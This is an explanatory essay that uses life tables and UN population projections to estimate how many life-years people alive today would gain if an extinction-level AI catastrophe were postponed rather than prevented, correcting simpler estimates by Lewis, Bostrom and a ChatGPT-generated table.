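# How many life-years people alive today gain if an extinction-level AI catastrophe is postponed

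## What does it mean to count the life-years gained by a delay?

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, and some of them want governments to stop its development. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban in a recent book. A ban or a slower pace of development might prevent the catastrophe or only postpone it. Even a postponement would give people alive today some extra years of life, and we can estimate how many.

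Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone in 2035, but something, such as a treaty, a technical obstacle or luck, delays it until 2045. These dates are illustrative, not a forecast. Consider a girl who is 10 in 2035, a woman who is 40 and a man who is 80.

The girl almost certainly gains ten years, because very few ten-year-olds die before they turn twenty. She then dies with everyone else in 2045. The woman also gains ten years, unless she is one of the few who die in their forties. The man's gain is less certain. He gains ten years if he would otherwise have lived for another fifteen, but only six if his heart would have failed in 2041 anyway. In that case he loses no years to the 2045 catastrophe, because he is already dead.

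The strike date is when the catastrophe would kill everyone if nothing changed, here about nine years from now. In general, a person gains either the length of the delay or the life they would have had left at the strike date without the catastrophe, whichever is shorter.

From here on, postponement means that the catastrophe still happens, only later, and prevention means that it never happens and people go on dying of ordinary causes at ordinary rates. The man whose heart fails in 2041 gains six years whether the catastrophe is postponed to 2045 or prevented. The girl gains some sixty years more from prevention than from postponement. People who die before the 2035 strike date gain nothing from either. That includes most of today's 90-year-olds, since at current American death rates only about 12% of them would still be alive nine years from now.

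The count includes everyone alive now and nobody born later. The United Nations, in *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024), put the world population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and it has grown a little since. If the catastrophe happened in 2035, a ten-year-old killed in it would be counted because she is a baby today, but a six-year-old would not, because she has not been born yet.

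### Reading the gain from a life table

A life-year is one year lived by one person. Ten people who each live one year longer together gain ten life-years, and so does one person who lives ten years longer.

Nobody knows when a given 80-year-old would have died, but demographers know quite precisely how the deaths in a large group of 80-year-olds are spread over time. A life table gives, for each age, the share of people who survive to it and the average number of years they have left. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) follows an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns. At the death rates of 2024, 553 of them die before their first birthday, which leaves 99,447. Another 40 die in the second year of life. The table applies the death rate for each later age to those still alive, and 58,997 people reach their 80th birthday and 2,116 their 100th.

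Three columns of the table matter here:

- The survivors, l(x), are the number of people out of the original 100,000 who reach age x.
- The person-years lived above an age, T(x), are all the years that the group goes on to live after age x, added together. For age 80 the total is 552,320.
- Remaining life expectancy, e(x), is the second figure divided by the first. At age 80 that is 552,320 years shared among 58,997 people, or 9.4 years each.

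Remaining life expectancy is easy to confuse with life expectancy at birth, which was 79.0 years in the United States in 2024. Subtracting a person's age from that figure gives an impossible answer for an 80-year-old, minus one year. The figure is an average that includes people who die young, and an 80-year-old has already survived those ages.

The same columns give the average number of life-years gained by a delay. For people who are 80 at the strike date, the gain from a ten-year delay is the person-years lived above age 80 minus those lived above age 90, divided by the number who reached 80. The subtraction removes the years people would still lose to the catastrophe. The American table gives the following averages for the three ages in the example.

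| Age in 2035 | Share who would live to 2045 | Average gain from a ten-year postponement | Average gain from prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | 10.0 years | 69.5 years |
| 40 | 97.2% | 9.9 years | 41.0 years |
| 80 | 43.7% | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |

In the last row, 80-year-olds gain an average of 7.3 years from a ten-year delay, even though they have an average of 9.4 years left. The gain is smaller because the rule holds for each person separately but not for the average. If one 80-year-old has two years left and another has eighteen, they have an average of ten. A ten-year delay gives the first person two years and the second ten, an average of six, because the second person still loses the eight years that fall after the new date. In the American table, 44% of 80-year-olds would live through the whole delay and gain the full ten years. The rest would die during it, after 5.3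 years on average.

A ten-year postponement gives 80-year-olds nearly four-fifths of the life-years that prevention would give them, 40-year-olds about a quarter, and ten-year-olds about a seventh. The young gain more years from the delay than the old do, but they also have far more years left to lose when it ends.

All these averages describe people who are alive in 2035. The averages are lower when calculated from today, because some people will die before then. The man who is 80 in 2035 is 71 now and has about a 77% chance of reaching 80, based on the American figures. This reduces his expected gain from the delay from 7.3 years to 5.6. The correction is tiny for the girl and the woman.

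The figures here are American because Arias and colleagues print every column for every year of age. Mortality is somewhat higher in the world as a whole. GeoRank's *Life expectancy*, a web page that draws on United Nations life tables for 2026, implies that people aged 10, 40 and 80 have on average 66.8, 38.8 and 8.5 years left. These numbers are lower than the American ones by two or three years at the younger ages and about one year at 80, so the pattern is the same. The total for eight billion people depends on how many are at each age.

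### Period and cohort tables

The American table is a period table, which means it applies the death rates of a single year, 2024, to a newborn's whole life, as though a baby born then would face the 2024 risks of an 80-year-old when she reached 80 in 2104. Our World in Data's *Period versus cohort measures* (2023) calls the imaginary newborns in such a table a "synthetic cohort" and treats the resulting life expectancy as a summary of one year's death rates, not a prediction of how long anyone will live. During the pandemic, for example, world life expectancy at birth fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021 and returned to 72.6 in 2022, on GeoRank's figures, though newborns' prospects for the 2080s did not fall and recover in the same way.

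A cohort table follows real people born in the same year and uses the death rate for each age in the year they reach it. Death rates have mostly been falling, so cohort figures are usually higher than period figures. People born in France in 1930 had a period life expectancy of 57 years but lived 69 years on average, according to Our World in Data's *On average, people have lived much longer than the period life expectancy*.

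A cohort table can't be completed until everyone in it has died, so statisticians must project the missing death rates for people still living. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) does this every two years. In its May 2026 release, a British woman aged 26 in 2026 has a remaining life expectancy of 58.0 years on period rates and 62.6 on cohort rates. For a man of the same age, the figures are 54.3 and 59.2.

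Cohort figures are the better guide to how long people will live, but unlike period figures, they depend on assumptions about future death rates. The main British projection assumes that death rates below age 90 will eventually fall by 1.1% a year. If they fell by 0.5% a year instead, girls born in 2024 would live to 87.1 on average. If they fell by 1.9%, the average would be 94.0, almost seven years higher. In its guide to the two methods, the ONS calls such figures projections rather than forecasts and expects them to be wrong to some extent.

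The choice of table matters a good deal for prevention, which gives people their whole remaining lives, including the distant years on which the two kinds of table differ most. It matters much less for a short postponement. A woman who is 26 today will be 35 in 2035, and in the American table women of that age already live an average of 9.93 of the next ten years, so preventing every death between 35 and 45 would add less than a month. Falling death rates could raise the gain much only among old people, many of whom would die during the delay.

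### Why anyone counts this way

Most arguments about human extinction are about people who do not exist yet. If humanity survives, the number of future lives could be enormous, and on some ethical theories that number outweighs everything else. Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, states the underlying assumption that bringing someone into existence for fifty happy years is just as good as giving fifty more happy years to someone already alive. Many people reject this and think that creating happy people matters far less than making people happy, or does not matter at all.

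Lewis argues that extinction would still be a disaster if they are right, because everyone alive would die early, and that was 7.6 billion people when he wrote. As far as he knew, nobody had "crunched the numbers" on what preventing extinction would be worth to those people alone, so he made a rough estimate. Bostrom also limits his analysis to people who exist now, noting that earlier work on the timing of advanced AI had mostly included all possible future generations.

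Philosophers call this outlook the person-affecting view. On this view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, so creating extra people adds no value. Its defenders disagree about which people count.

A different motive is distrust of very long-range reasoning. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to policies that impose large, concrete harms on people alive today for speculative benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full. Slowing AI down might cause such harms by holding back medical advances. Concern for people alive today therefore does not by itself settle whether delay is good. Lewis uses it to show that reducing the risk of extinction is reasonably cost-effective, while Bostrom uses it to argue that waiting long for safer AI is often a mistake. They disagree about what else a delay would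 change, especially how much longer people might live if advanced AI went well.

Someone can also make the count without holding the view. A person who cares a great deal about future generations may still want to know how much of the loss would fall on people already alive, and can add the rest separately.

### Starting assumptions

The simplest version of the arithmetic takes four things for granted.

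- The strike date is known. In the example everyone would die in 2035, and the delay moves that to 2045 exactly. In reality anyone making the calculation would have to work with a spread of possible dates.
- Death is certain and universal. Without the delay the catastrophe kills everyone at once in 2035, and with it everyone still alive dies in 2045. Nobody survives in a shelter, and the extra ten years do nothing to make the catastrophe less likely. This is a harsh assumption, because the usual reason for wanting more time is to use it to make AI safer.
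- Mortality is otherwise ordinary. Before the catastrophe, and during the delay, people die at the rates in the life tables. AI neither cures diseases nor causes smaller disasters along the way, and whatever brings about the delay costs no lives of its own.
- Every life-year counts equally. A year at 85 weighs as much as a year at 15, a year of illness as much as a year of health, and a year in the 2040s as much as one in the 2030s. Bostrom's first models also treat near and distant years alike, and he then tests what happens when later years count for less.

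## How many years do people alive today have left, and how fast will their number fall?

People alive today have about 365 billion years of life left, an average of 44 each, if death rates at every age stay where they are now. Their number will fall by about 8% over the next ten years and faster after that, and half of them will be dead by around 2070. These are our estimates from United Nations data. Lewis and Bostrom have published lower estimates of the average, 32.5 and 40 years respectively, but both start from the same faulty subtraction.

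### Adding up the years

If P(x) is the number of people now aged x, and e(x) is their remaining life expectancy (the average number of years they have left), the total years left for everyone alive today is the sum of P(x) × e(x) over all ages.

The standard source for P(x) is the UN's *World Population Prospects*. The UN still lists the 2024 edition as its flagship report, and Visic expects the next one in July 2027 (*Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*). Visic's tables, based on the 2024 edition, give 8.30 billion people on 1 July 2026, with a median age of 31.1. Just under a quarter are under 15, and about a tenth are 65 or over.

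For e(x) we need a life table for the whole world. GeoRank's figures give people aged 10, 40 and 80 an average of 66.8, 38.8 and 8.5 more years. Life expectancy at birth is about 73.8 years, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). We filled in the other ages with the Gompertz–Makeham law, a standard formula in which the yearly risk of death is a small constant plus a part that grows by a fixed percentage with each year of age. This version fits the three GeoRank figures to the first decimal place:

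yearly death rate at age x = 0.00088 + 0.0592 × exp(0.0946 × (x − 80))

The part of the risk of death that grows with age is 5.9% a year at age 80 and doubles with every 7.3 years of age. Under this formula, 96% of ten-year-olds reach 40 and 50% reach 80. The formula doesn't work for small children, whose risk is highest just after birth. The life expectancies at birth and at age ten imply that about 4% of newborns die before they turn ten, and we assumed most of those deaths happen in infancy.

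The population column below comes from Visic, and the other columns are our own calculation.

| Age now | People (millions) | Average years left | Life-years left (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 1,310 | 71.3 | 93.4 |
| 10–19 | 1,356 | 62.2 | 84.3 |
| 20–29 | 1,234 | 52.8 | 65.2 |
| 30–39 | 1,200 | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| 40–49 | 1,045 | 34.4 | 36.0 |
| 50–59 | 895 | 25.7 | 23.0 |
| 60–69 | 675 | 18.0 | 12.2 |
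| 70–79 | 411 | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| 80 and over | 174 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| All ages | 8,301 | 44.8 | 372 |

Young people have a disproportionate share of the remaining life-years. Those under 20 are 32% of the population and have 48% of the years, while those aged 60 and over are 15% and have 5%.

The total of 372 billion is slightly too high because it applies one world life table to every country. The median age is 19.5 in Africa and 43.1 in Europe, on Visic's figures, so a large share of the world's children live in countries where adults tend to die earlier. Most of the world's old people live elsewhere, and the world table's death rates for old age are mainly based on them. Applying those rates to a child in Niger or Chad gives the child too many years. According to Bostrom, life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average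 remaining years among people now living there is much smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but it doesn't close.

An exact total would need a separate calculation for each country. We instead subtracted 2%, a figure we chose by judgement. That leaves about 365 billion life-years, or 44 per person.

This total uses period death rates, so it assumes that death rates at each age won't fall. The UN expects them to fall, and projects that world life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054, as the Brazilian news site A Gazeta reports in *Por que dizem que população mundial atingiu 8,2 bilhões*.

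The British projections give a rough idea of the effect: 26-year-olds have 8 or 9% more years left on cohort rates than on period rates. A gain of 8% for the whole world would raise the total to about 395 billion. Old people would gain less because they have less time to benefit, while poor countries have more room to improve than Britain. A total between 380 and 400 billion seems reasonable if death rates keep falling at roughly their recent pace. We use 365 billion as the main figure because it is based on observed death rates.

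The population count is also uncertain. A Gazeta quotes the demographer Jakub Bijak, who calls counting the world's people an inexact science. A 1% error in the count would change the total by nearly four billion life-years, much less than the effect of falling death rates.

### Why life expectancy minus average age is too low

In 2018, Lewis made a simpler estimate without the table, which he described as very naive. He subtracted the mean age of the living, 38, from life expectancy at birth, 70.5 years, which left 32.5 years per person. For the 7.6 billion people then alive, that came to 247 billion life-years. He used this total as the starting point for estimating how cost-effective it is to reduce the risk of extinction.

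Bostrom uses a similar shortcut, subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of 73 years and rounding the result to 40 years "for simplicity". For today's population, 40 years each would give 332 billion life-years.

Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth underestimates their remaining years at every age after birth, not only at 80. For a 40-year-old it gives 73.8 minus 40, or 33.8 years, when the real average is 38.8. For a ten-year-old it gives 63.8 years instead of 66.8. The subtraction falls short because people who have reached a given age live to be older, on average, than newborns do.

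*In a Stationary Population, the Average Lifespan of the Living* (Wrigley-Field and Feehan, 2021) calculates how large the difference is. If a census were taken on one day every year, a person who lives to 80 would be counted 80 times, while a baby who lives for one month would probably not be counted at all. The people alive on any given day are therefore a sample in which long lives are over-represented in proportion to their length, which statisticians call length bias. The same bias appears if you ask schoolchildren how many children there are in their family. The average answer is higher than the average family size because a family with six children can give six answers and a family with one child can give only one.

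Their result applies to a stationary population, one with constant birth and death rates, no migration and no growth. If σ is the standard deviation of ages at death (a measure of how widely they are spread), then:

average lifespan of people now alive = e(0) + σ² / e(0)

The extra term is zero only if everyone dies at the same age. It is large when many people die young and others live to be old. Wrigley-Field and Feehan illustrate this with model life tables, which represent typical patterns of mortality. In two of the tables, life expectancy at birth is 60 years, but the people alive at any moment live to 68 on average if the standard deviation of age at death is 22 years, and to 74 if it is 29. In a third table, newborns live only 21 years on average, but the people alive at any moment live to almost 52. At recent American life expectancies, the extra term is only about two to six years.

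This formula also gives the exact error in the shortcut for a stationary population. A person's lifespan is their present age plus the years they have left, so the average number of years left is the average lifespan of people now alive minus their average age. The shortcut subtracts the average age from life expectancy at birth instead, so its answer is too low by σ² / e(0).

The world's population is not stationary, but we can measure the error from assuming that it is. We calculate from Visic's table that the mean age of the world population in 2026 is 34.3. Adding the average of 44 years remaining gives an average lifespan of about 78.3 years for people now alive, 4.5 years above life expectancy at birth.

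In a stationary population, the average age equals the average number of years left, as Goldstein explains in *Life lived equals life left in stationary populations*. People alive today are 34 years old on average and have an average of 44 years left. The ten-year gap exists mainly because the population has long been growing, so it has more young people than a stationary population would.

Lewis's figure is 11.5 years lower than ours. About 4.5 years of the gap comes from subtracting mean age from life expectancy. Another 3.7 years comes from his mean age of 38, which is too high even for 2026, and the population was younger when he wrote. The last 3.3 years comes from his life expectancy of 70.5, compared with 73.8 now. Together with population growth since 2018, these three differences account for the whole gap between his 247 billion life-years and our 365 billion.

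Bostrom's figure of 40 years is closer, partly by luck. He subtracts the median age, which is about three years lower than the mean because a minority of very old people raises the mean. This gives him almost 42 years, whereas the mean would have given him less than 39. He then rounds down to 40, which is about 9% below our estimate, a small error for a model he presents as very simple.

A better shortcut is the remaining life expectancy of a person of median age. *Average Remaining Lifetimes Can Increase as Human Populations Age* (Sanderson and Scherbov, 2005) uses this number to measure how old a population is. The younger half of the population can expect more years than this, and the older half can expect fewer. Our fitted table gives a person at the world median age of 31.1 about 47 more years. This is a little higher than the average of 44 for the same reason that the median age is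 lower than the mean.

Sanderson and Scherbov also found that remaining life expectancy at the median age changes slowly, even in countries that are ageing quickly. Germany's median age rose from 34.5 in 1960 to 39.9 in 2000, but the number of years a German of median age had left rose slightly, from 38.9 to 39.2. For Japan, they forecast that the median age would rise by almost 14 years between 2000 and 2040, while remaining life expectancy at that age would fall by only about six years, from 41.1 to 35.0.

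Falling death rates and new births keep the figure up in these countries. Only falling death rates can do so for the present population, because we don't count anyone born from now on. The present population's remaining life-years fall by one each year for every member still alive.

### How many will still be alive

The survivor curve, N(t), is the number of people alive today who will still be alive t years from now if no catastrophe occurs. We can calculate it in two ways.

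The first way uses the life table. For each age x, we multiply the number of people now by the share who survive another t years, l(x + t) divided by l(x). Adding the results for all ages gives N(t). For example, 554 million people are now aged 40 to 44, and our fitted table implies that 73% of them, or 403 million, will be alive in thirty years, at ages 70 to 74. The same calculation gives about 96% for the 689 million people now aged 10 to 14 and less than 1% for the 243 million now aged 70 to 74.

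The following table gives the result for the whole population. To allow for differences between countries, we made each death come 2% sooner than the world table implies.

| Years from now | Share dead | Still alive (billions) | Deaths per year over the previous decade (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 7.6 | 70 |
| 20 | 19% | 6.7 | 85 |
| 30 | 31% | 5.7 | 100 |
| 40 | 44% | 4.7 | 110 |
| 50 | 58% | 3.5 | 115 |

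The fall speeds up because the present population is young. About 61% are under 40, and few of them will die in the next twenty years. Over the following decades they reach the ages at which most people die. Deaths level off at about 115 million a year in the 2070s and 2080s, then decline because fewer people are left. After 80 years about 5% of the present population remains, nearly all of whom are children or teenagers today.

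If we add up the number of survivors in each year until nobody is left, we again get 365 billion life-years, because a person with 30 years left is counted 30 times.

The second way to find N(t) uses the UN's population projections and needs no life table. In mid-2050, the survivors of the mid-2025 population will be everyone aged 25 or over, so we can count them by subtracting the under-25s from the projected total for 2050.

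UN projections imply that 6.41 billion of the 8.23 billion people alive in 2025, or 78%, will still be alive in 2050. The UN projects a total population of about 9.66 billion for 2050. This is consistent with *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026), which projects that the total will pass nine billion by 2037 and ten billion by 2058. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024), a summary of the same UN projections, puts the number of people under 25 in 2050 at 3.25 billion. We subtract this group, a third of the total, because its members are too young to have been alive in 2025.

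The UN projects that 22% of people alive today will die within 25 years. Our life-table curve gives between 24 and 25%, a difference of about 200 million people. We would expect our figure to be higher, since the UN assumes that death rates will fall and we hold them constant. The choice between constant and falling death rates makes a fairly small difference over 25 years.

Another advantage of the UN method is that mistakes in predicting births don't affect the number of survivors. Long-range population projections depend heavily on births, which are hard to predict. A Gazeta notes that the UN now expects 6% fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier. But a mistake about births between 2025 and 2050 would change the total for 2050 and the number of under-25s by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other would still give the same number of survivors. Only a mistake about deaths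 among people already alive would change it.

### Two curves that fall too fast

We compared our survivor curve with two others. ChatGPT generated the first, which someone then used in an online debate about whether to slow down AI. The second follows from the constant-hazard model, a simplification in Bostrom's paper in which everyone faces the same yearly risk of death whatever their age. The percentages are shares of the present population who have died.

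| Years from now | Our life-table estimate | ChatGPT's table | Constant hazard of 1/40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| 20 | 19% | 25% | 39% |
| 30 | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| 40 | 44% | 74% | 63% |
| 50 | 58% | 86% | 71% |

ChatGPT's table is right about the first ten years but badly overstates deaths after that. In the table, 74% of people alive today are dead after 40 years, which leaves 26% alive. People under 16 already make up 26% of the world population, so even if every one of them survived, everyone now 16 or older would have to be dead by 2066, including today's 20-year-olds, who would be only 60. The 50-year figure is even less plausible, because it leaves 14% alive, which is fewer people than there are children under ten today.

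The error matters in arguments about delay because it overstates how many people alive today would die of ordinary causes during a 30-year wait for safer AI. The share is half on ChatGPT's figures and less than a third on ours.

A different problem with the constant-hazard model is that it ignores age. Bostrom converts his figure of 40 years left into a yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, so the share of people still alive after t years is exp(−t/40). Using one death rate for everyone at every date makes the mathematics of his timing model much easier, but it also means that a child of ten and a woman of 90 both have 40 years left, and will still have 40 years left in 2050 if they are alive.

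The model's average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but its deaths come at the wrong times. At 2.5% a year, more than 200 million people would die in the first year. Bostrom writes in his introduction that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. After 25 years, 46% of people have died in the model, while the UN projections imply 22%. Too few deaths later offset this early excess. The model has fewer survivors than the UN projections until 65 to 70 years from now, and more after that. After a century, it still has 8% of today's population alive, or about 680 million people, all of them over 100.

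No constant death rate can match both the number of deaths today and the average number of years people have left. A rate of 0.75% a year would match today's deaths, but it would give people an average of 133 years left. A rate that gives a realistic average produces too many deaths at the start, because real people have a low risk of death for decades and then a high one. For a delay of a few years in the near future, the model therefore overstates deaths from ordinary causes by a factor of about three.

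## How many life-years does a delay of a given length buy?

If a catastrophe were about to kill everyone today, postponing it for one year would give the present population about 8.3 billion life-years. Postponing it for ten years would give them about 80 billion, which is 22% of what they would gain if the catastrophe never happened, and fifty years would give them about 307 billion, or 84%. Each further year of delay adds less than the one before because fewer of today's people are still alive.

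### From one person to everyone

Suppose a woman would die of ordinary causes R years from now. A catastrophe due in s years means that she dies after R years or s years, whichever comes first. If the strike date moves back by d years, she dies after R years or s + d years, whichever comes first. The difference is her gain:

gain = min(R, s + d) − min(R, s)

A person gains no life-years from the delay if she dies before the strike date. Otherwise she gains the smaller of d, the length of the delay, and R − s, the life she would have had left at the strike date.

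Nobody knows R for each of 8.3 billion people, so we can't add up these gains person by person. We can instead count the same life-years date by date, using the survivor curve, N(t), which gives the number of people still alive at each date.

In this example, five people alive at the strike date would live for another 1, 2, 4, 9 and 30 years if there were no catastrophe. The catastrophe comes five years late. In the table below, a 1 marks each year of the delay that a person lives through.

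| Years the person had left | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Person's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Number alive** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | **17** |

Each row adds up to one person's gain, and each column adds up to the number of people alive in that year. Either set of totals sums to 17 life-years, so we can calculate the total gain from the number of people alive each year, without knowing which person dies when.

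With eight billion people and time divided into very short steps, the column totals become the survivor curve, and adding them up gives the area under it. The delay gain is therefore:

G(s,d) = ∫ N(t) dt, from t = s to t = s + d

If the catastrophe never happens, the area continues until nobody in the present population is left. This is the prevention gain, V(s). A delay buys the part of that area that lies before the new date:

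G(s,d) = V(s) − V(s + d)

If a catastrophe due now is postponed by ten years, people alive today gain about 80 billion life-years, the difference between V(0), which is 365 billion, and V(10), which is about 285 billion. The 7.6 billion of them still alive at the new date then lose the remaining 285 billion, an average of 37 or 38 years each.

The area formula also shows that delays add up. A ten-year delay yields exactly as many life-years as a four-year delay followed by a six-year one, so it doesn't matter whether the time comes from one treaty or a series of smaller setbacks.

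### The same calculation from a life table

A person now aged x has a chance of l(x + t) / l(x) of being alive t years from now. Adding up this chance over the whole delay gives the person's expected gain, which we can read from the T(x) column, the years lived above each age:

expected gain = (T(x + s) − T(x + s + d)) / l(x)

Multiplying by the number of people of each age and adding the results gives G(s,d) again.

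For example, if a catastrophe due now came ten years late, people who are 80 now would gain an average of 6.9 years of life. In GeoRank's world table, 490 of every 1,000 newborns reach 80 and 183 reach 90. Adding up the survivors at each age in between gives about 3,370 years of life, and dividing by the 490 alive at 80 gives the average. If the catastrophe were due some years from now, the divisor would still be the number alive at the person's present age, so the average would include people who die before the original date and gain nothing.

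Demographers call this quantity temporary life expectancy, the average number of years that people of a given age live between that age and a chosen later age. Thomas and James (2014), in *Changes in mortality and human longevity in Kerala*, give the same formula for a period that starts now, credit it to a 1984 paper by Arriaga, and use it to study falling death rates in that Indian state. Ordinary life expectancy depends on death rates at the oldest ages, for which developing countries often have poor data. Temporary life expectancy avoids this problem by stopping at a chosen age.

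The life-years a person gains from a delay can't exceed the length of the delay. Similarly, *Educational Disparities in Preventable Deaths*, a comparison of Mexico and Spain, measures the years people live between ages 30 and 75, which can't exceed 45 per person.

We can read the Kerala figures as gains from a twenty-year delay. A 60-year-old man there could expect to live 9.3 of the next twenty years at the death rates of the 1930s, and 14.7 at those of 2001–08. The delay would have gained him over five years more in the later period because he was more likely to survive those twenty years. At American death rates for 2024, the figure for a 60-year-old man is 16.8 years, calculated from the tables of Arias and colleagues.

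Lower death rates make less difference for young people because they can already expect to live through most of the delay. Thomas and James find that 15-year-old boys in Kerala could expect to live 22.1 of the next 25 years in the 1930s and 24.6 in 2001–08.

Actuaries calculate the same quantity when they price an annuity, a contract that pays a fixed sum every year while the buyer is alive. A *temporary* annuity stops after an agreed number of years, and a *deferred* one starts only after a waiting period. Suppose an 80-year-old buys an annuity that pays £1,000 a year, in small instalments, for at most ten years. If buyers die at the rates in the world table, the insurer pays out £6,900 on average, compared with £8,500 for a lifetime annuity.

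Our formula gives the fair price, at zero interest, of a deferred temporary annuity that pays one unit a year, with a waiting period of s years and a term of d years. A real insurer would charge less because it can invest the money until payments fall due. Zero interest corresponds to counting every life-year equally, whenever someone lives it.

### If the catastrophe were due now

A delay of any given length gains the most life-years if the catastrophe would otherwise strike immediately, because nobody alive today would have died of other causes first. The totals below come from the survivor curve, with death rates held constant and the 2% correction for differences between countries applied.

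| Length of delay | Total gain (billions of life-years) | Average per person | Share of the prevention gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.023 | 1 day | 0.006% |
| 1 year | 8.27 | 0.996 years | 2.3% |
| 5 years | 40.7 | 4.9 years | 11% |
| 10 years | 79.7 | 9.6 years | 22% |
| 20 years | 152 | 18.3 years | 42% |
| 50 years | 307 | 37 years | 84% |
| Catastrophe never happens | 365 | 44 years | 100% |

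A one-day delay gives 8.3 billion people one day each, which adds up to about 23 million life-years. Preventing the early deaths of half a million people who would each have lived another 44 years, the average remaining life expectancy, would save about as many life-years but concentrate them in far fewer people.

The totals for short delays are quite reliable. A ten-year delay gains an estimated 79.7 billion life-years, and the maximum is 83 billion, even if nobody alive today dies in that decade. If falling death rates raised the gain from preventing the catastrophe entirely from 365 to 395 billion life-years, the gain from a ten-year delay would rise by only about 0.3 billion, while the gain from a fifty-year delay would rise by about 10 billion, to 317 billion.

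### Why each further year buys less

Each extra year of delay adds roughly one life-year for every person alive today who is still living in that year. The first year therefore adds 8.27 billion life-years, the eleventh about 7.6 billion and the fifty-first about 3.4 billion.

The gain from each extra decade of delay declines slowly at first. The first decade adds about 80 billion life-years, the second 72 billion, the third 63 billion, the fourth 52 billion and the fifth 41 billion. All the years after that add only 58 billion, so extending a delay from fifty years to a hundred increases the total gain by less than a fifth, whereas extending it from ten years to twenty increases it by 90%.

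A delay of about 25 years gains half as many life-years as preventing the catastrophe would. This is because people have an average of 44 years left, and nearly everyone lives through most of the first 25. Only those who survive that long gain any of the later years.

The gain shrinks only because the count leaves out people born from now on, not because the delay becomes less effective or later years are worth less.

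### Two shortcuts and their errors

Multiplying the population by the years of delay always overestimates the gain, because some people would die during the delay anyway.

| Length of delay | Population × years (billions) | Survivor curve (billions) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.30 | 8.27 | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 83.0 | 79.7 | 4% |
| 50 years | 415 | 307 | 35% |

For a one-year delay, we can work out the error from the number of deaths. Statistics Times gives the UN's figure of 63.6 million deaths for 2026. Roughly three million of these are babies born during the year, who are not part of the present population. The remaining 60 million or so people miss half of the year on average, because their deaths are spread across it. The shortcut therefore overcounts by about 30 million life-years.

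The error grows faster than the delay because, in a longer delay, more people die and those who die miss more years on average. Nearly 700 million people die during a ten-year delay, and they miss an average of almost five years each. During a fifty-year delay, 4.8 billion people die and miss an average of over 22 years each.

If deaths stayed at about 62 million a year, the error would grow with the square of the delay. This gives a better rule of thumb:

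G(0,d) ≈ 8.3d − 0.031d² (in billions of life-years)

This approximation gives 79.9 billion life-years for a ten-year delay and 153.6 billion for a twenty-year delay, both within about 1% of the full calculation. For a fifty-year delay it gives about 337 billion, which is 10% too high, because yearly deaths among people alive today nearly double over that period.

Multiplying today's population by the length of the delay doesn't work for very long delays. Beyond 44 years, the product exceeds 365 billion life-years, the gain from preventing the catastrophe, so postponement would appear better than prevention.

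Bostrom's constant-hazard model instead underestimates the gain, because it assumes too many early deaths. With its 2.5% yearly risk of death, the gain from a delay of d years is 8.3 × 40 × (1 − exp(−d/40)) billion life-years. This comes to 73 billion for ten years and 237 billion for fifty, which are 8% and 23% below the life-table estimates. For delays of up to about twenty years, multiplying the population by the years of delay is more accurate.

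### Who gains the years

A ten-year delay gives almost everyone under 60 nearly ten more years of life. The table below breaks down the gain by age. It uses the world life table without the 2% correction, which barely changes the result over ten years.

| Age now | Average gain (years) | Average years left without a catastrophe | Gain as share of years left | Group's total gain (billions of life-years) |
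|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 9.9 | 71.3 | 14% | 13.0 |
| 10–19 | 9.9 | 62.2 | 16% | 13.5 |
| 20–29 | 9.9 | 52.8 | 19% | 12.2 |
| 30–39 | 9.9 | 43.4 | 23% | 11.9 |
| 40–49 | 9.8 | 34.4 | 28% | 10.2 |
| 50–59 | 9.6 | 25.7 | 37% | 8.6 |
| 60–69 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 50% | 6.1 |
| 70–79 | 7.9 | 11.5 | 69% | 3.3 |
| 80 and over | 5.4 | 6.2 | 88% | 0.9 |

As in the American figures, younger people gain more years but a smaller share of their remaining life expectancy. The delay saves 15% of a ten-year-old's remaining years and 81% of an 80-year-old's. For a 90-year-old, it is nearly as good as prevention, saving 4.3 of the 4.5 years remaining.

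The same pattern appears between men and women. GeoRank's figures imply that an 80-year-old woman gains 7.2 years on average and a man of the same age 6.5, because she is more likely to survive the decade. But her life expectancy is 9.1 years and his is 7.7, so the delay saves a smaller share of her remaining life (79%) than of his (84%).

A short delay spreads its benefits more evenly across age groups than prevention does. People under 20 receive 33% of the life-years from a ten-year delay, close to their share of the population, compared with 48% from prevention. People aged 60 and over receive 13% from the delay and 5% from prevention. These shares give a year of life the same weight at every age.

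A longer delay also gives younger people nearly the full benefit of prevention. A fifty-year postponement gives a 40-year-old an average of 37.9 of the 38.8 years that prevention would, since few people live past 90. A ten-year-old gains 48 years out of 66.8, because they would most likely still be alive, at 60, when the catastrophe came.

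## How does the gain depend on when the catastrophe would strike?

A ten-year delay gains people alive today about 80 billion life-years if the catastrophe would otherwise strike now, and about 29 billion if it would otherwise strike in fifty years. The gain from preventing the catastrophe falls faster, from 365 billion to 58 billion. A ten-year delay therefore gains 22% as many life-years as prevention in the first case and 50% as many in the second.

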